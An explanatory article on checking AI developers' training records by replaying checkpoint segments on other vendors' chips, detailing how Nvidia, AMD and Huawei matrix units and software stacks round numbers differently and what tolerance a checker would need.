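# Checking an AI training run by replaying it on another vendor's chips

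## What does replaying a training run check, and why might the chips differ?

Replaying a training run tests a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and records the data and settings used between them. A checker, such as an auditor, a regulator or another government, loads one checkpoint, repeats the training that followed it and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment, and the checker usually repeats only a sample of segments. If the results agree, the record very likely describes training that really took place.

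Computers round most of the numbers they calculate, and chips of different designs round at different points, so an honest developer and an honest checker can follow the same record and finish with slightly different models. The checker therefore has to allow some difference, and the largest difference it allows is called its tolerance. This has become a practical problem because some Chinese developers now train on Huawei's Ascend chips, while a checker elsewhere is more likely to own GPUs (graphics processing units) from Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI training.

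### A training step and its record

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters, and training changes them in many small steps. Each step begins with the forward pass: the chips multiply a batch of text, encoded as numbers, through the model's weight matrices layer by layer, and the result is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss function condenses the gap between those probabilities and the actual text into one number. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers to find the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved. Finally the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, applies the gradient. In its simplest form, with weights W, gradient g and a step size η called the learning rate, the rule is

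W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(t)

Most optimizers in use are more elaborate. Adam, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to compute each update. A checkpoint therefore has to hold these averages as well as the weights, or the replay will go wrong at its first step. At 32 bits per number, the weights of a model with 285 billion parameters take up 1.14 terabytes, and Adam's averages would bring the total to about 3.4 terabytes.

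The checker also needs the training data in the exact order used in the original run, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. It needs the random seeds, which are the starting values a program uses to generate its "random" choices, such as the initial weights. It also needs the code and all its settings, including the learning rate at each step, the batch size, the number formats, the software versions, and how the developer divided the work among its chips.

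Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, complicates the data part. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report by China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes a setup in which one pool of chips generates attempts while another updates the model, and an unfinished attempt can resume under newer weights after an update. A checker who regenerated this data would be unlikely to get the same text. The developer would have to log every attempt as it occurred and hand over the log as a dataset, so the replay would cover the updates but not the generation.

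### Shavit's scheme

The use of replay to police agreements about AI goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs at home and to verify each other's compliance, which is harder, much as international inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. The scheme assumes that a developer is willing to break a rule as long as it still appears to comply.

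The check starts with the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, which briefly pauses the work at random moments and copies the weights then in memory. On a large run, each chip holds only part of the model, so each copy contains only that part. The developer stores the copy, and the firmware records its hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew them could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.

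Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100, and each logs a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine about 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching any run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. Supply-chain monitoring has to confirm that the developer's total is really 100,000.

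A fragment of weights reveals nothing by itself, and this is where replay comes in. For each snapshot the developer must produce what Shavit calls a training transcript: the settings and seed, the ordered data, and a series of full checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. So the checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W(i) and W(i+k), that lie k steps apart. It starts from W(i), carries out the k steps on the recorded data, arrives at its own version W′(i+k), and accepts the segment if

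‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖₂ < ε

The expression on the left is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. ε is the tolerance. Shavit took this test from Proof-of-Learning, a method Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021, intended to let a developer prove ownership of a model.

The replay would run on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that is cut off from the outside world, to keep the developer's data and weights secret. The developer commits to its transcript in advance by handing over hashes of it, and supplies the real files only inside the cluster. The checker then learns whether the run passed.

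A passed replay is evidence that the transcript is accurate, but the checker must still examine the transcript to learn whether the developer broke a rule. Shavit hoped that checkers could use the transcript to find out, among other things, how much computing the run used, whether the training text contained code for exploiting security holes, what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning, and how well the finished model does on agreed tests. A rule might also combine several of these, for instance by capping the test scores of any model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code.

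Shavit acknowledges that in 2023 nobody had a sound protocol, meaning one that accepts a true transcript with near certainty and makes it impractical to construct a false one that passes. Other researchers had already forged records that passed the original Proof-of-Learning test. In later work on treaties, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Shavit gives no number for the tolerance, only a small ε that depends on the hardware noise and on k. To avoid compatibility problems, Shavit suggests one trusted cluster for each type of training chip, which assumes that the checker can get the same type of chip as the developer.

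### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

Compatibility is a problem because of how chips store numbers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit stores the sign, some bits store the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest store the fraction, which holds the digits. More fraction bits put neighbouring numbers closer together. The chip has to round any value that falls between two storable numbers to one of them.

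The unit roundoff, u, is an upper bound on the relative rounding error. If a value x lies within the format's normal range, the nearest storable number is x(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u. With m fraction bits, u = 2^−(m+1). The table lists the four formats that matter most in AI training, with bit layouts from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how each format stores one third.

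| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Unit roundoff | Nearest value to 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²⁴ (0.00000006) | 0.33333334 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹¹ (0.0005) | 0.33325 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁸ (0.004) | 0.33398 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2⁻⁴ (0.06) | 0.34375 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. BF16 covers the same wide range as FP32 but is less precise than FP16.

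A replay would match exactly if every chip rounded the same values at the same points, but a sum of many numbers can be added in many orders, each with its own intermediate results to round. Badash and colleagues illustrate this with the FP16 numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives the correct total of 1. If the chip starts with −65504 + 1 instead, the exact answer is −65503, but neighbouring FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the chip rounds back to −65504. Adding 65504 then gives 0. Each addition follows the rules of floating-point arithmetic, but floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

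Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, consists of sums like these. The 285-billion-parameter model in *TeleChat to Xing4* represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so each entry in a product over that dimension is a sum of 4,096 terms. Chips add these terms in circuits called matrix units, whose designers choose the order and precision of the addition and seldom document them fully. Badash and colleagues multiplied a row of four numbers by a column of four on two Nvidia GPUs. The exact answer was 0.002; an A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. The paper also reports that these two generations of chip add in the same structure, which seems hard to reconcile with the example, so the example is better taken as proof that honest results can differ than as an explanation of why.

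### What a checker could aim for

One aim of a replay is to reproduce a run bit for bit on the same chip. Even this takes effort, since Shavit expected two repetitions of a run to diverge through hardware-level noise alone. Badash and colleagues trace part of the variation to software that changes the order of operations. A developer can prevent this by fixing the order, though that often slows the run. The replay also needs the same model of chip, since the two Nvidia GPUs produced different results from the same four numbers.

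Getting identical bits on a different chip is much harder, because the checker must imitate the other chip's rounding as well as its arithmetic. Badash and colleagues exactly reproduced matrix multiplication from three generations of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor. Their method requires knowing which GPU did the original work, and they did not test any Ascend chips.

A checker can also replay the run on a different chip and accept results that match within a tolerance. This is by far the cheapest option, but also the least secure. Badash and colleagues object that there is no formal guarantee that the differences between chips are "small enough" to ignore, and that a dishonest party might hide deliberate changes within the tolerance. The objection seems right, but how much it matters depends on how wide the tolerance has to be and what a cheat could hide within it. Researchers can measure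 both.

### Which chips developers use, and which the checker can get

Developers often do not disclose which chips they trained on. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the documents and code of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, as of early May 2026. Of 3,876 models, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of training on Nvidia chips, and more than 40% gave no sign of their training chips. The Nvidia count may be too high, because the method treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's software stack, as strong evidence, and a developer may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. Among notable labs, only Zhipu AI recorded training on Huawei's Ascend chips in its own documents. Press reports say that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips,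 but DeepSeek's model cards and technical reports do not confirm this. A checker needs to know which chip produced the record to choose a sensible tolerance.

Huawei's Ascend chips have their own design, with a matrix unit called the Cube unit, and their own software stack, CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes CANN as the layer through which all programs reach the chip. China Telecom's lab used Ascend hardware throughout for a 29-billion-parameter model that it has released. *TeleChat to Xing4* also reports pretraining (the long first phase of training, on general text) of the 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards.

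Huawei also trained a larger model, openPangu-2.0-Pro, on Ascend. According to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026), it has 505 billion parameters, was trained on about 34 trillion tokens, and can be downloaded by anyone. Huawei published the training code too in September 2026, and 李 (2026), in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, notes that the code can continue training from an existing checkpoint, as a replay must. An outsider still could not replay the run from the code and final weights alone, because a replay also needs the 34 trillion tokens in order, the seeds and the intermediate checkpoints.

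*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that interprets and generates images and was trained, evaluated and put into everyday use entirely on Ascend chips. Its developers started from GPU code and had to rebuild several kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip, because no Ascend versions existed. A checker with Nvidia GPUs would have to do the reverse, rebuilding Ascend kernels for GPUs, and then show that the replacements compute the same thing.

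*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training, the later phase that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, for the DeepSeek-V4 family on an Ascend system. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, gives the Shenzhen government's figure of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for such work. A model could thus be trained partly on Nvidia chips and partly on Ascend chips, and a checker would want a different tolerance for each part. The mismatch can also involve other suppliers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*, trained an image generator on K100 accelerators from the Chinese company Sugon. Ascend-trained models are growing in size but remain the exception. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that frontier Chinese labs such as DeepSeek largely rely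 on Nvidia for training and use domestic chips more to run the models afterwards.

A foreign checker could perhaps buy Ascend chips in small numbers. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company cannot meet demand even within China and has no plan for a full international rollout, though it ships limited volumes to some countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A Chinese checker who wanted to replay an American run would have a similar problem, because Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips are not directly available in China, according to The Straits Times.

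A government may also distrust the chipmaker. Shavit worries that a chipmaker and a developer might collude on firmware that secretly switches off the logging. A government that suspected this would have little reason to replay the run on the same supplier's chips and drivers, even if it could buy plenty of them, and would prefer hardware it knows.

In a likely case, the developer trains on Ascend 910C cards and the checker replays the run on Nvidia GPUs. A tolerance ε that suits two identical chips would probably cause the checker to reject an honest developer's record, because it doesn't allow for the differences between the Cube unit and Nvidia's circuits or between CANN and CUDA. Raising ε to cover them also gives a dishonest developer more room to hide a false declaration about the data or the settings.

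## Why do the matrix units of different chips return different numbers?

Matrix units return different numbers because no standard specifies how to add up a row of products. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic defines the result of a single addition or multiplication to the last bit, but manufacturers decide how their chips compute longer sums (*Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers*, 2025). Because manufacturers seldom document their choices, most public knowledge comes from researchers who feed a chip carefully chosen numbers and study the results. They have done this in detail for Nvidia and AMD chips.

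Every entry d of a matrix product follows the same formula:

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ

The a's come from a row of one matrix, the b's from a column of the other, and c is the running sum. A matrix unit adds only a few products at a time, so a long sum takes several passes, and the d from each pass becomes the c of the next.

### One dot product, step by step

The four-number example from Badash and colleagues multiplies the row (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by the column (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), with everything in FP16 and c equal to 0. FP16 stores 0.001 as about 0.0010004, so the exact answer for the stored numbers is about 0.0020008. The steps below trace this example through the A100's circuit as described in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), which presents software models of the matrix units in eleven Nvidia GPUs.

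The unit first multiplies the pairs, without rounding. An FP16 number has 11 significant bits (ten fraction bits plus a leading 1 that isn't stored), so a product needs at most 22, and FP32 has room for 24. The four products are 65504, 0.0010004, −65504 and 0.0010004.

Next the unit lines up the products, much as a person adding on paper lines up the decimal points. It finds the largest exponent among the terms and shifts the others to the right to match. The register has a fixed number of places, so any bits shifted past the end are lost. The A100 keeps 24 binary places below the leading bit of the largest term. Here the largest term is 65504, whose leading bit stands for 2¹⁵, so the last place kept is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Both small products are smaller than that, so they are lost.

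The unit then adds what is left, 65504 + 0 − 65504 + 0, and gets 0. Each aligned term takes 26 bits, and adding nine terms (eight products and c) can need four more, so the accumulator is 30 bits wide. Finally, the unit converts the total to FP32, which keeps 23 bits after the leading bit, and returns 0.

An H100 keeps one more bit when it lines up the terms, so it returns an answer that is 2% too low instead of zero. Its last bit is worth 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.00098, and each small product is just over that. The unit keeps 2⁻¹⁰ from each, cuts off the rest and returns 2⁻⁹, or 0.00195.

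The model fits the 0 that Badash and colleagues report from an L40S, but not their 0.0020 from an A100. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two chips' FP16 units behave identically, and Badash and colleagues' reconstruction of the A100's unit also gives 0 for these numbers. The software on the A100 may have run the multiplication so that the two large products were added first, which would give 0.0020, but this is a guess.

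### Where the designs differ

The table compares six designs that take FP16 or BF16 inputs and return an FP32 result. The Nvidia rows come from Khattak and Mikaitis, and the AMD rows from *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026). The last column shows each model's answer for the example above, worked out by hand and not measured on the chips.

| Chip and generation | Places kept when lining up | Products added at once | When the running sum enters | Rounding to FP32 | Example (exact: 0.0020008) |
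|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (Volta) | 23 | 4 | with the products | cut off | 0 |
| Nvidia A100, L40S (Ampere, Ada Lovelace) | 24 | 8 | with the products | cut off | 0 |
| Nvidia H100, B200 (Hopper, Blackwell) | 25 | 16 | with the products | cut off | 0.0019531 |
| AMD MI100 (CDNA 1) | all | 4 (FP16) or 2 (BF16) | with the products | to nearest | 0.0020008 |
| AMD MI210, MI250 (CDNA 2) | rounds to FP32 after every addition | in pairs, within groups of 4 (2 for some BF16 instructions) | after each group | to nearest | 0 |
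| AMD MI300A, MI300X (CDNA 3) | 24 | 8 | after the products | to nearest | 0 |

Only CDNA 1 adds the products within a group exactly. Khattak and colleagues tested it with a large term, a small term and a third term that they made smaller and smaller. However tiny the third term was, it still made the result round in the correct direction. An earlier study had concluded that the chip kept only three extra bits. The unit rounds after each group of four FP16 products, so a sum of 4,096 products still involves 1,024 roundings. AMD dropped the design in CDNA 2.

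Group size, the number of terms a unit adds in one pass, also matters on Nvidia's chips because the unit rounds after each pass. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 1,024 passes on a V100, 512 on an A100 and 256 on an H100. Two chips that keep the same number of digits could still return different results if one rounds twice as often.

Two chips can also return different results, without either being faulty, because they add c at different points in the sum. Suppose c is 1 and the products are 2⁻²⁵, 2⁻²⁵ and 2⁻²⁴, which add up to exactly 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next larger FP32 number. An MI300X adds the products to each other first and returns 1 + 2⁻²³. The model of the A100 aligns all the terms with the 1, which drops both 2⁻²⁵ terms, then truncates the remaining 2⁻²⁴ and returns 1.

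Nvidia's units cut off the extra bits when they convert to FP32, which always moves the result towards zero. In a sum that keeps growing, these errors all go in the same direction, whereas rounding to nearest makes some errors positive and some negative. Khattak and colleagues used their models to simulate a method that builds accurate matrix products out of several low-precision ones. With FP16 and BF16 inputs, the B200's error was consistently larger than that of the three AMD designs, and it grew with the length of the sum. When Khattak and Mikaitis changed the simulated B200 to round to nearest, its error fell. In some of their FP16 tests, the old V100, which keeps the fewest places, had an error about a hundred times lower than the B200's at a million terms. So a checker can't assume that the newer of two chips is closer to the exact answer and use it as the reference.

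When CDNA 3 shifts the running sum to line it up with larger products, it rounds towards minus infinity, so positive and negative sums are rounded differently. For example, with a single product of 1 and a running sum of 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, it returns 1, but with every sign flipped it returns −(1 + 2⁻²³) instead of −1. In *MMA-Sim*, a Microsoft Research study, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that this can bias results in certain conditions. They also found that AMD had changed the rounding for FP8, which reduces the problem. The effect was small in simulations by Khattak and colleagues, because the running sum is usually larger than the new products and the asymmetric rounding then happens at much less significant bits.

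Equal products can lead to different sums. On a V100, adding 2⁻²³ twice to 2.25 gives the right answer if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but gives 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25. The unit leaves the first product unnormalized, with a lower exponent, which keeps the small terms from being cut off. Predicting the output therefore requires the original factors as well as the products.

### Very small and very large numbers

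Subnormal numbers are floating-point values between zero and the smallest ordinary value, and they have fewer significant digits. In FP16 they are smaller than 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006, and gradients can be that small. CDNA 2 replaces subnormal FP16 inputs with zero, so multiplying 2⁻²⁴ by 1 gives 0, while CDNA 1, CDNA 3 and the Nvidia units keep them. Xie and colleagues cite a report from the developers of PyTorch, an AI programming framework, that the range of CDNA 2's 16-bit instructions was too narrow for stable training.

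Nvidia's units have their own limit for BF16, whose products can be far smaller than anything FP32 can store. They align the products to the largest exponent, but treat that exponent as at least −132 on an A100 and at least −133 on an H100. Contributions near that minimum can be kept on one chip and lost on the other.

On an Nvidia unit, a BF16 product can exceed FP32's maximum as long as the final sum is within range, but CDNA 3 immediately turns such a product into infinity. Products this large would be rare in a healthy training run, but they would ruin a replay because an infinity spreads to everything calculated from it.

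The choice of number format probably matters more than these extremes. BF16 products have at most 16 significant bits, so fewer of them lose bits when the unit shifts them. In another simulation by Khattak and colleagues, of an iterative signal-processing calculation, the MI100 and MI300 gave almost identical results in BF16 despite their different designs. The MI210's results differed more from the rest. They ran the simulation on one example matrix and say the result is not conclusive.

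The differences between chips are much larger in FP8. The FP8 units of the L40S and H100 keep only 13 binary places when they line up products to add them, while those of the B200 keep 25. Once a sum on an H100 has reached 1, any product smaller than 2⁻¹³, about 0.00012, is lost, but a product about 4,000 times smaller would still count on a B200. According to Xie and colleagues, DeepSeek reported that the accumulation precision on Hopper chips, such as the H100, was too low for stable FP8 training. Replaying an FP8 run on the next generation of Nvidia chip could thus involve a larger difference per operation than replaying a BF16 run on another company's chip.

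### How researchers recover a hidden circuit

Khattak and Mikaitis, and separately Xie and colleagues, treated the chips as black boxes and started with inputs that each isolate one design choice. To find how many places a unit keeps, they can give it products equal to 1 and −1, which cancel, along with a small number that they halve repeatedly until it drops out of the answer. To find the order of addition, Xie and colleagues use one huge number, its negative, and many copies of a tiny number. The unit loses the tiny numbers it adds before the huge ones cancel and keeps those it adds afterwards, so dividing the output by the tiny number gives a count of how many came later. Repeating this with the huge numbers in other positions reveals the whole order.

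Earlier researchers had also used targeted tests. Most worked out the inputs by hand, while Valpey (2025) used a theorem prover, a program that searches for inputs satisfying given logical conditions. All such tests can find only the features somebody thought to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore turned their findings into a software model, ran the model and the real chip on large numbers of random inputs, and investigated every mismatch.

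Random inputs exposed many errors that the targeted tests had missed. On 100,000 random FP16 cases, a model built from the targeted tests alone disagreed with a V100 22.5% of the time, with an A100 15.5% and with an H100 13%. An older model of the V100 was wrong in 55.4% of cases. Most of the mismatches came from the unadjusted products described above, which nobody had tested for. A user of the software later reported more mismatches with very small BF16 and 19-bit numbers, which led to the discovery of the exponent floor. With both problems corrected, the models matched the GPUs in every case, across 10 million random inputs for each format and range of values and 100 million in an extended BF16 test.

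Random testing can't prove that two circuits are the same. A pair of 16-term inputs in an 8-bit format already has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Khattak and colleagues put a number on what is left. If N random cases produce no mismatch, then with confidence 1 − ε the true chance of a mismatch on a case drawn the same way is below

p = 1 − ε^(1/(N+1)) ≈ ln(1/ε) / (N+1)

Here ε is the accepted risk of being wrong, unrelated to the checker's tolerance. With N = 10⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 4.3 billion sixteen-term dot products, so the bound would allow roughly 6,000 errors in one multiplication. It also describes random inputs, and the numbers in a real training run follow other patterns. The better reasons to trust the models are that the circuits are fairly simple and that two groups independently found the same behaviour. Xie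 and colleagues modelled ten architectures, eight from Nvidia and two from AMD, and tested each instruction on over a million random inputs. Khattak and colleagues checked their own AMD findings against this work and found that its software agreed with the hardware, although the accompanying paper gives 31 places at one point in CDNA 3 where the chip keeps 32.

Khattak and colleagues conclude that software cannot make different matrix units return the same numbers. A developer can fix the random seeds, the choice of instruction and the order of operations, but cannot widen an accumulator or change how a circuit rounds. The conclusion applies to the low-precision instructions that make training fast. Nvidia's FP64 matrix units follow IEEE 754 at each step and add one product at a time, but training a large model in FP64 would be far too slow.

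### Huawei's Cube unit

None of these models covers a Huawei chip, so they don't show how many places the Cube unit keeps, how many products it adds at once, when it adds the running sum, how it rounds or how it handles subnormal numbers. The method should work on Huawei's chips too, since it needs no help from the manufacturer. It requires an Ascend chip and a way to issue a single matrix instruction, so that library software cannot change the order of the additions.

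*Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides some coarser evidence on Ascend. The study generated 100,000 artificial models by splicing together pieces of about 4,000 real ones, and ran them with the same random inputs on five kinds of chip. Two outputs counted as equal if they differed by no more than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value. AMD's MI300X agreed with an Nvidia H200 in 99.8% of cases, Intel's Max 1100 in 99.6%, Huawei's Ascend 910B in 95% and Apple's M4 Pro in 86%.

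The 95% figure describes the whole chip with its software. Wen and colleagues trace the disagreements mainly to faulty implementations of individual operations, different handling of exceptional values such as infinities, and instruction scheduling. Their spliced models also contain combinations that no developer would train. The Cube unit's rounding could be very close to Nvidia's or quite far from it without changing the figure much, so a checker could not use the figure to set a tolerance for a training run.

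Matrix units also differ in the number formats they support. The Cube unit of the Ascend 910A, the first version of the 910, cannot multiply FP32 matrices natively. A program that needs such a multiplication must convert the numbers to FP16 or use other, slower circuits. If the record lists only "FP32", it could be unclear what the chip calculated, so the checker needs to know which conversion took place. Later Ascend chips support more formats, and Huawei has designed its own family, HiFloat.

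### When the other chip lacks the format

The differences between formats are greatest at 4 bits, where a number can take very few values. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's Blackwell chips can represent only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a useful range, software divides the numbers into blocks, and the numbers in each block share scaling information. A block holds 16 numbers in Nvidia's NVFP4, 32 in the open standard MXFP4, and 64 in Huawei's HiFloat4.

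Suppose 64 numbers are all 0.2 except the fortieth, which is 6. Any group that contains the 6 needs a scale of at least 1 to hold it, and at that scale 0.2 rounds to 0. NVFP4 would round 15 of the 6's neighbours to 0, and MXFP4 would round 31 of them to 0. The other numbers would stay close to 0.2 in both formats. HiFloat4 puts all 64 in one block with its own scaling rules. The values therefore differ before any chip multiplies them, and the differences are far larger than those caused by losing a bit in an accumulator.

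A checker whose chip lacks the developer's format can partly make up for this in software by rounding values according to that format's rules, storing them in a wider format such as BF16 or FP32, and multiplying those. If the rules are public, the inputs to the multiplication can match exactly. The results can still differ because the checker's chip uses a different multiplication circuit and accumulator from the developer's.

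A program can multiply identical FP8 numbers on the same Nvidia H100 and get two different answers, because the chip has two routes for FP8. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one route converts the inputs to FP16 and sends them to the FP16 unit. This route keeps 25 places, splits the products into two interleaved groups, and adds the running sum at the end with rounding to nearest. The native FP8 route keeps 13 places, adds 32 products together with the running sum, and cuts off the remainder. A checker who replays a HiFloat run in BF16 on an Nvidia GPU would see the same kind of difference, and nobody can calculate its size without a model of the Cube unit.

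Formats with the same name can also differ between chips. The largest value in CDNA 3's version of FP8 E4M3 is 240, while the version in the open standard reaches 448. An H100 can store 320 in E4M3, but CDNA 3's version cannot represent it. The checker would have to rescale the data or use a wider format.

### Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots

Training also depends on functions that matrix units don't calculate. Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, and normalisation layers and the Adam optimizer divide by square roots. Chips and their libraries usually approximate an exponential with a small lookup table or a short polynomial, and different choices sometimes give different last bits. IEEE 754 requires exactly rounded division and square roots, but fast routines often use approximations that take less computation. Badash and colleagues treat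 this as the easier part of the problem, because existing software reproduces GPU versions of such functions exactly on ordinary processors. They do not discuss the versions in Huawei's CANN.

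## What do compilers, fused kernels and libraries add to the difference?

A chip's matrix unit determines the arithmetic only within one small tile. Software determines how to cut a large matrix into tiles, in what order to add up their results, when to round an intermediate value and how to approximate an exponential. These choices can change a result even on the same chip. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran one model on Nvidia A100 GPUs under two versions of CUDA and found that the numbers inside the model differed by 1–5%.

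### One attention layer on two stacks

An attention layer lets each token in a text draw on the tokens before it. Three matrix multiplications, called projections, turn each token's numbers into a query, a key and a value. The layer then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of tokens, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V averages the values using those weights. A fourth projection then produces the output.

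A developer can write this as the same few lines of PyTorch for both chips, but the software underneath differs. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper about training an image-and-text model on Ascend chips, matches the parts of the two software stacks by function. The last column of the table adds what each part can change in a result.

| Function | CUDA | CANN | What it can change |
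|---|---|---|---|
| Operator library | cuDNN | aclNN | which kernel carries out an operation |
| Kernel templates | CUTLASS | Ascend C High-Level API | tile size and the order of adding tiles |
| Kernel language | CUDA C | Ascend C Low-Level API | merged or reordered instructions |
| Graph optimisation | TensorRT | Graph Engine | which operations share a kernel |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | the order of sums that span several chips |

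On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch usually passes the projections to cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. cuBLAS picks a kernel based on the matrix shapes, the number format and the library version. For some shapes it uses split-K, which cuts each long sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and then adds the results. A sum of 4,096 products rounds at different points if the kernel computes it as four sums of 1,024. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in cuBLAS's choices and had to list them shape by shape. On an Ascend chip, an add-on called torch_npu sends the same PyTorch call to a CANN kernel with its own tiles.

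Many developers on Nvidia GPUs compute the scores and the weighted sum with FlashAttention, a fused kernel that works through the earlier tokens block by block. It keeps a running maximum of the scores and a running sum of their exponentials, and rescales the running values at each new block. Changing the block size changes the rescalings and therefore the rounding. Chen and colleagues replaced FlashAttention with a fused Ascend operator, npu_fusion_attention. To imitate this operator on a GPU, a checker would need to know its block size, its order of addition and the format in which it holds the scores.

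The compiler also changes the arithmetic. Cankaya found that Nvidia's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition inside FlashAttention into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. It replaces a division in a normalisation layer with multiplication by a reciprocal, which can give a slightly different result. On a calculator with four decimal places, for example, 3 ÷ 3 is 1, but 3 × 0.3333 is 0.9999. Cankaya measured errors of up to two units in the last place in the GPU's built-in exponentials and reciprocals.

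A large model's matrices often don't fit on one chip, so developers split each matrix across several, which is called tensor parallelism. In some projections, each chip then holds part of every sum, and NCCL or HCCL adds the parts. Cankaya found that the number of GPUs sharing a matrix affects the result. Pipeline parallelism, which places whole layers on different GPUs, did not affect the result in a test with one, two and four A100s, because those GPUs only pass finished values to each other.

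A checker should therefore divide each matrix as the developer did, even if its own chips could hold larger pieces. They easily could, since an Ascend 910B has 64 GB of memory and the Nvidia chips in Chen and colleagues' comparison have 80 GB. Even with the same division, NCCL and HCCL may add numbers in different orders.

### Rounding in a fused kernel

A kernel usually writes its result to the chip's main memory, and in a BF16 model it first rounds the result to BF16. The next kernel starts from the rounded value. If a developer or compiler fuses the two kernels, the intermediate value can stay in a register as FP32 and skip that rounding.

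Attention can give different outputs with separate and fused kernels even when both implement the formula correctly. Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens, with scores of 10.03 and 10 and values of 2 and 1. A separate scoring kernel that stores its scores in BF16 rounds both to 10, because BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Softmax then gives each token a weight of 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A fused kernel keeps 10.03 in FP32, so the weights are 0.5075 and 0.4925 and the output is 1.5075, which is half a percent higher.

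The layer then stores its output in BF16, whose numbers just above 1.5 are about 0.0078 apart. The two versions store 1.5 and 1.5078. If the first score had been 10.01, the fused kernel would have produced 1.5025, and both versions would have stored 1.5. Storing the output in BF16 erases some small differences and enlarges others to the full gap between neighboring BF16 numbers.

Fusion can also change a sum without removing a BF16 rounding. An ordinary projection starts its running sum at zero, but FlashAttention adds each block's results to the sum of the earlier blocks' results. As the previous section showed, the size of the running sum determines which small products an Nvidia matrix unit drops.

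### Random and repeatable differences

Some programs return a different answer each time they run on the same chip. The usual cause is atomic addition, an instruction that lets many threads add to one memory cell without overwriting each other. The additions happen in the order the threads arrive, which depends on memory delays, clock speed and even temperature, so the last bits of the sum vary from run to run.

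Split-K, fusion and a different block size change the result, but the same software returns the same changed result every time. A checker can measure random variation by replaying a segment several times on one chip, but this would not reveal a repeatable difference between CUDA and CANN, because every replay would contain it.

Cankaya's tests suggest that most of the differences people call random are repeatable. The tests ran language models with two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, on rented Nvidia GPUs, using prompts that were typically 10,000 tokens long and no special settings for reproducibility. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and number of GPUs sharing each matrix stayed the same. Results from A100s at two cloud providers also matched.

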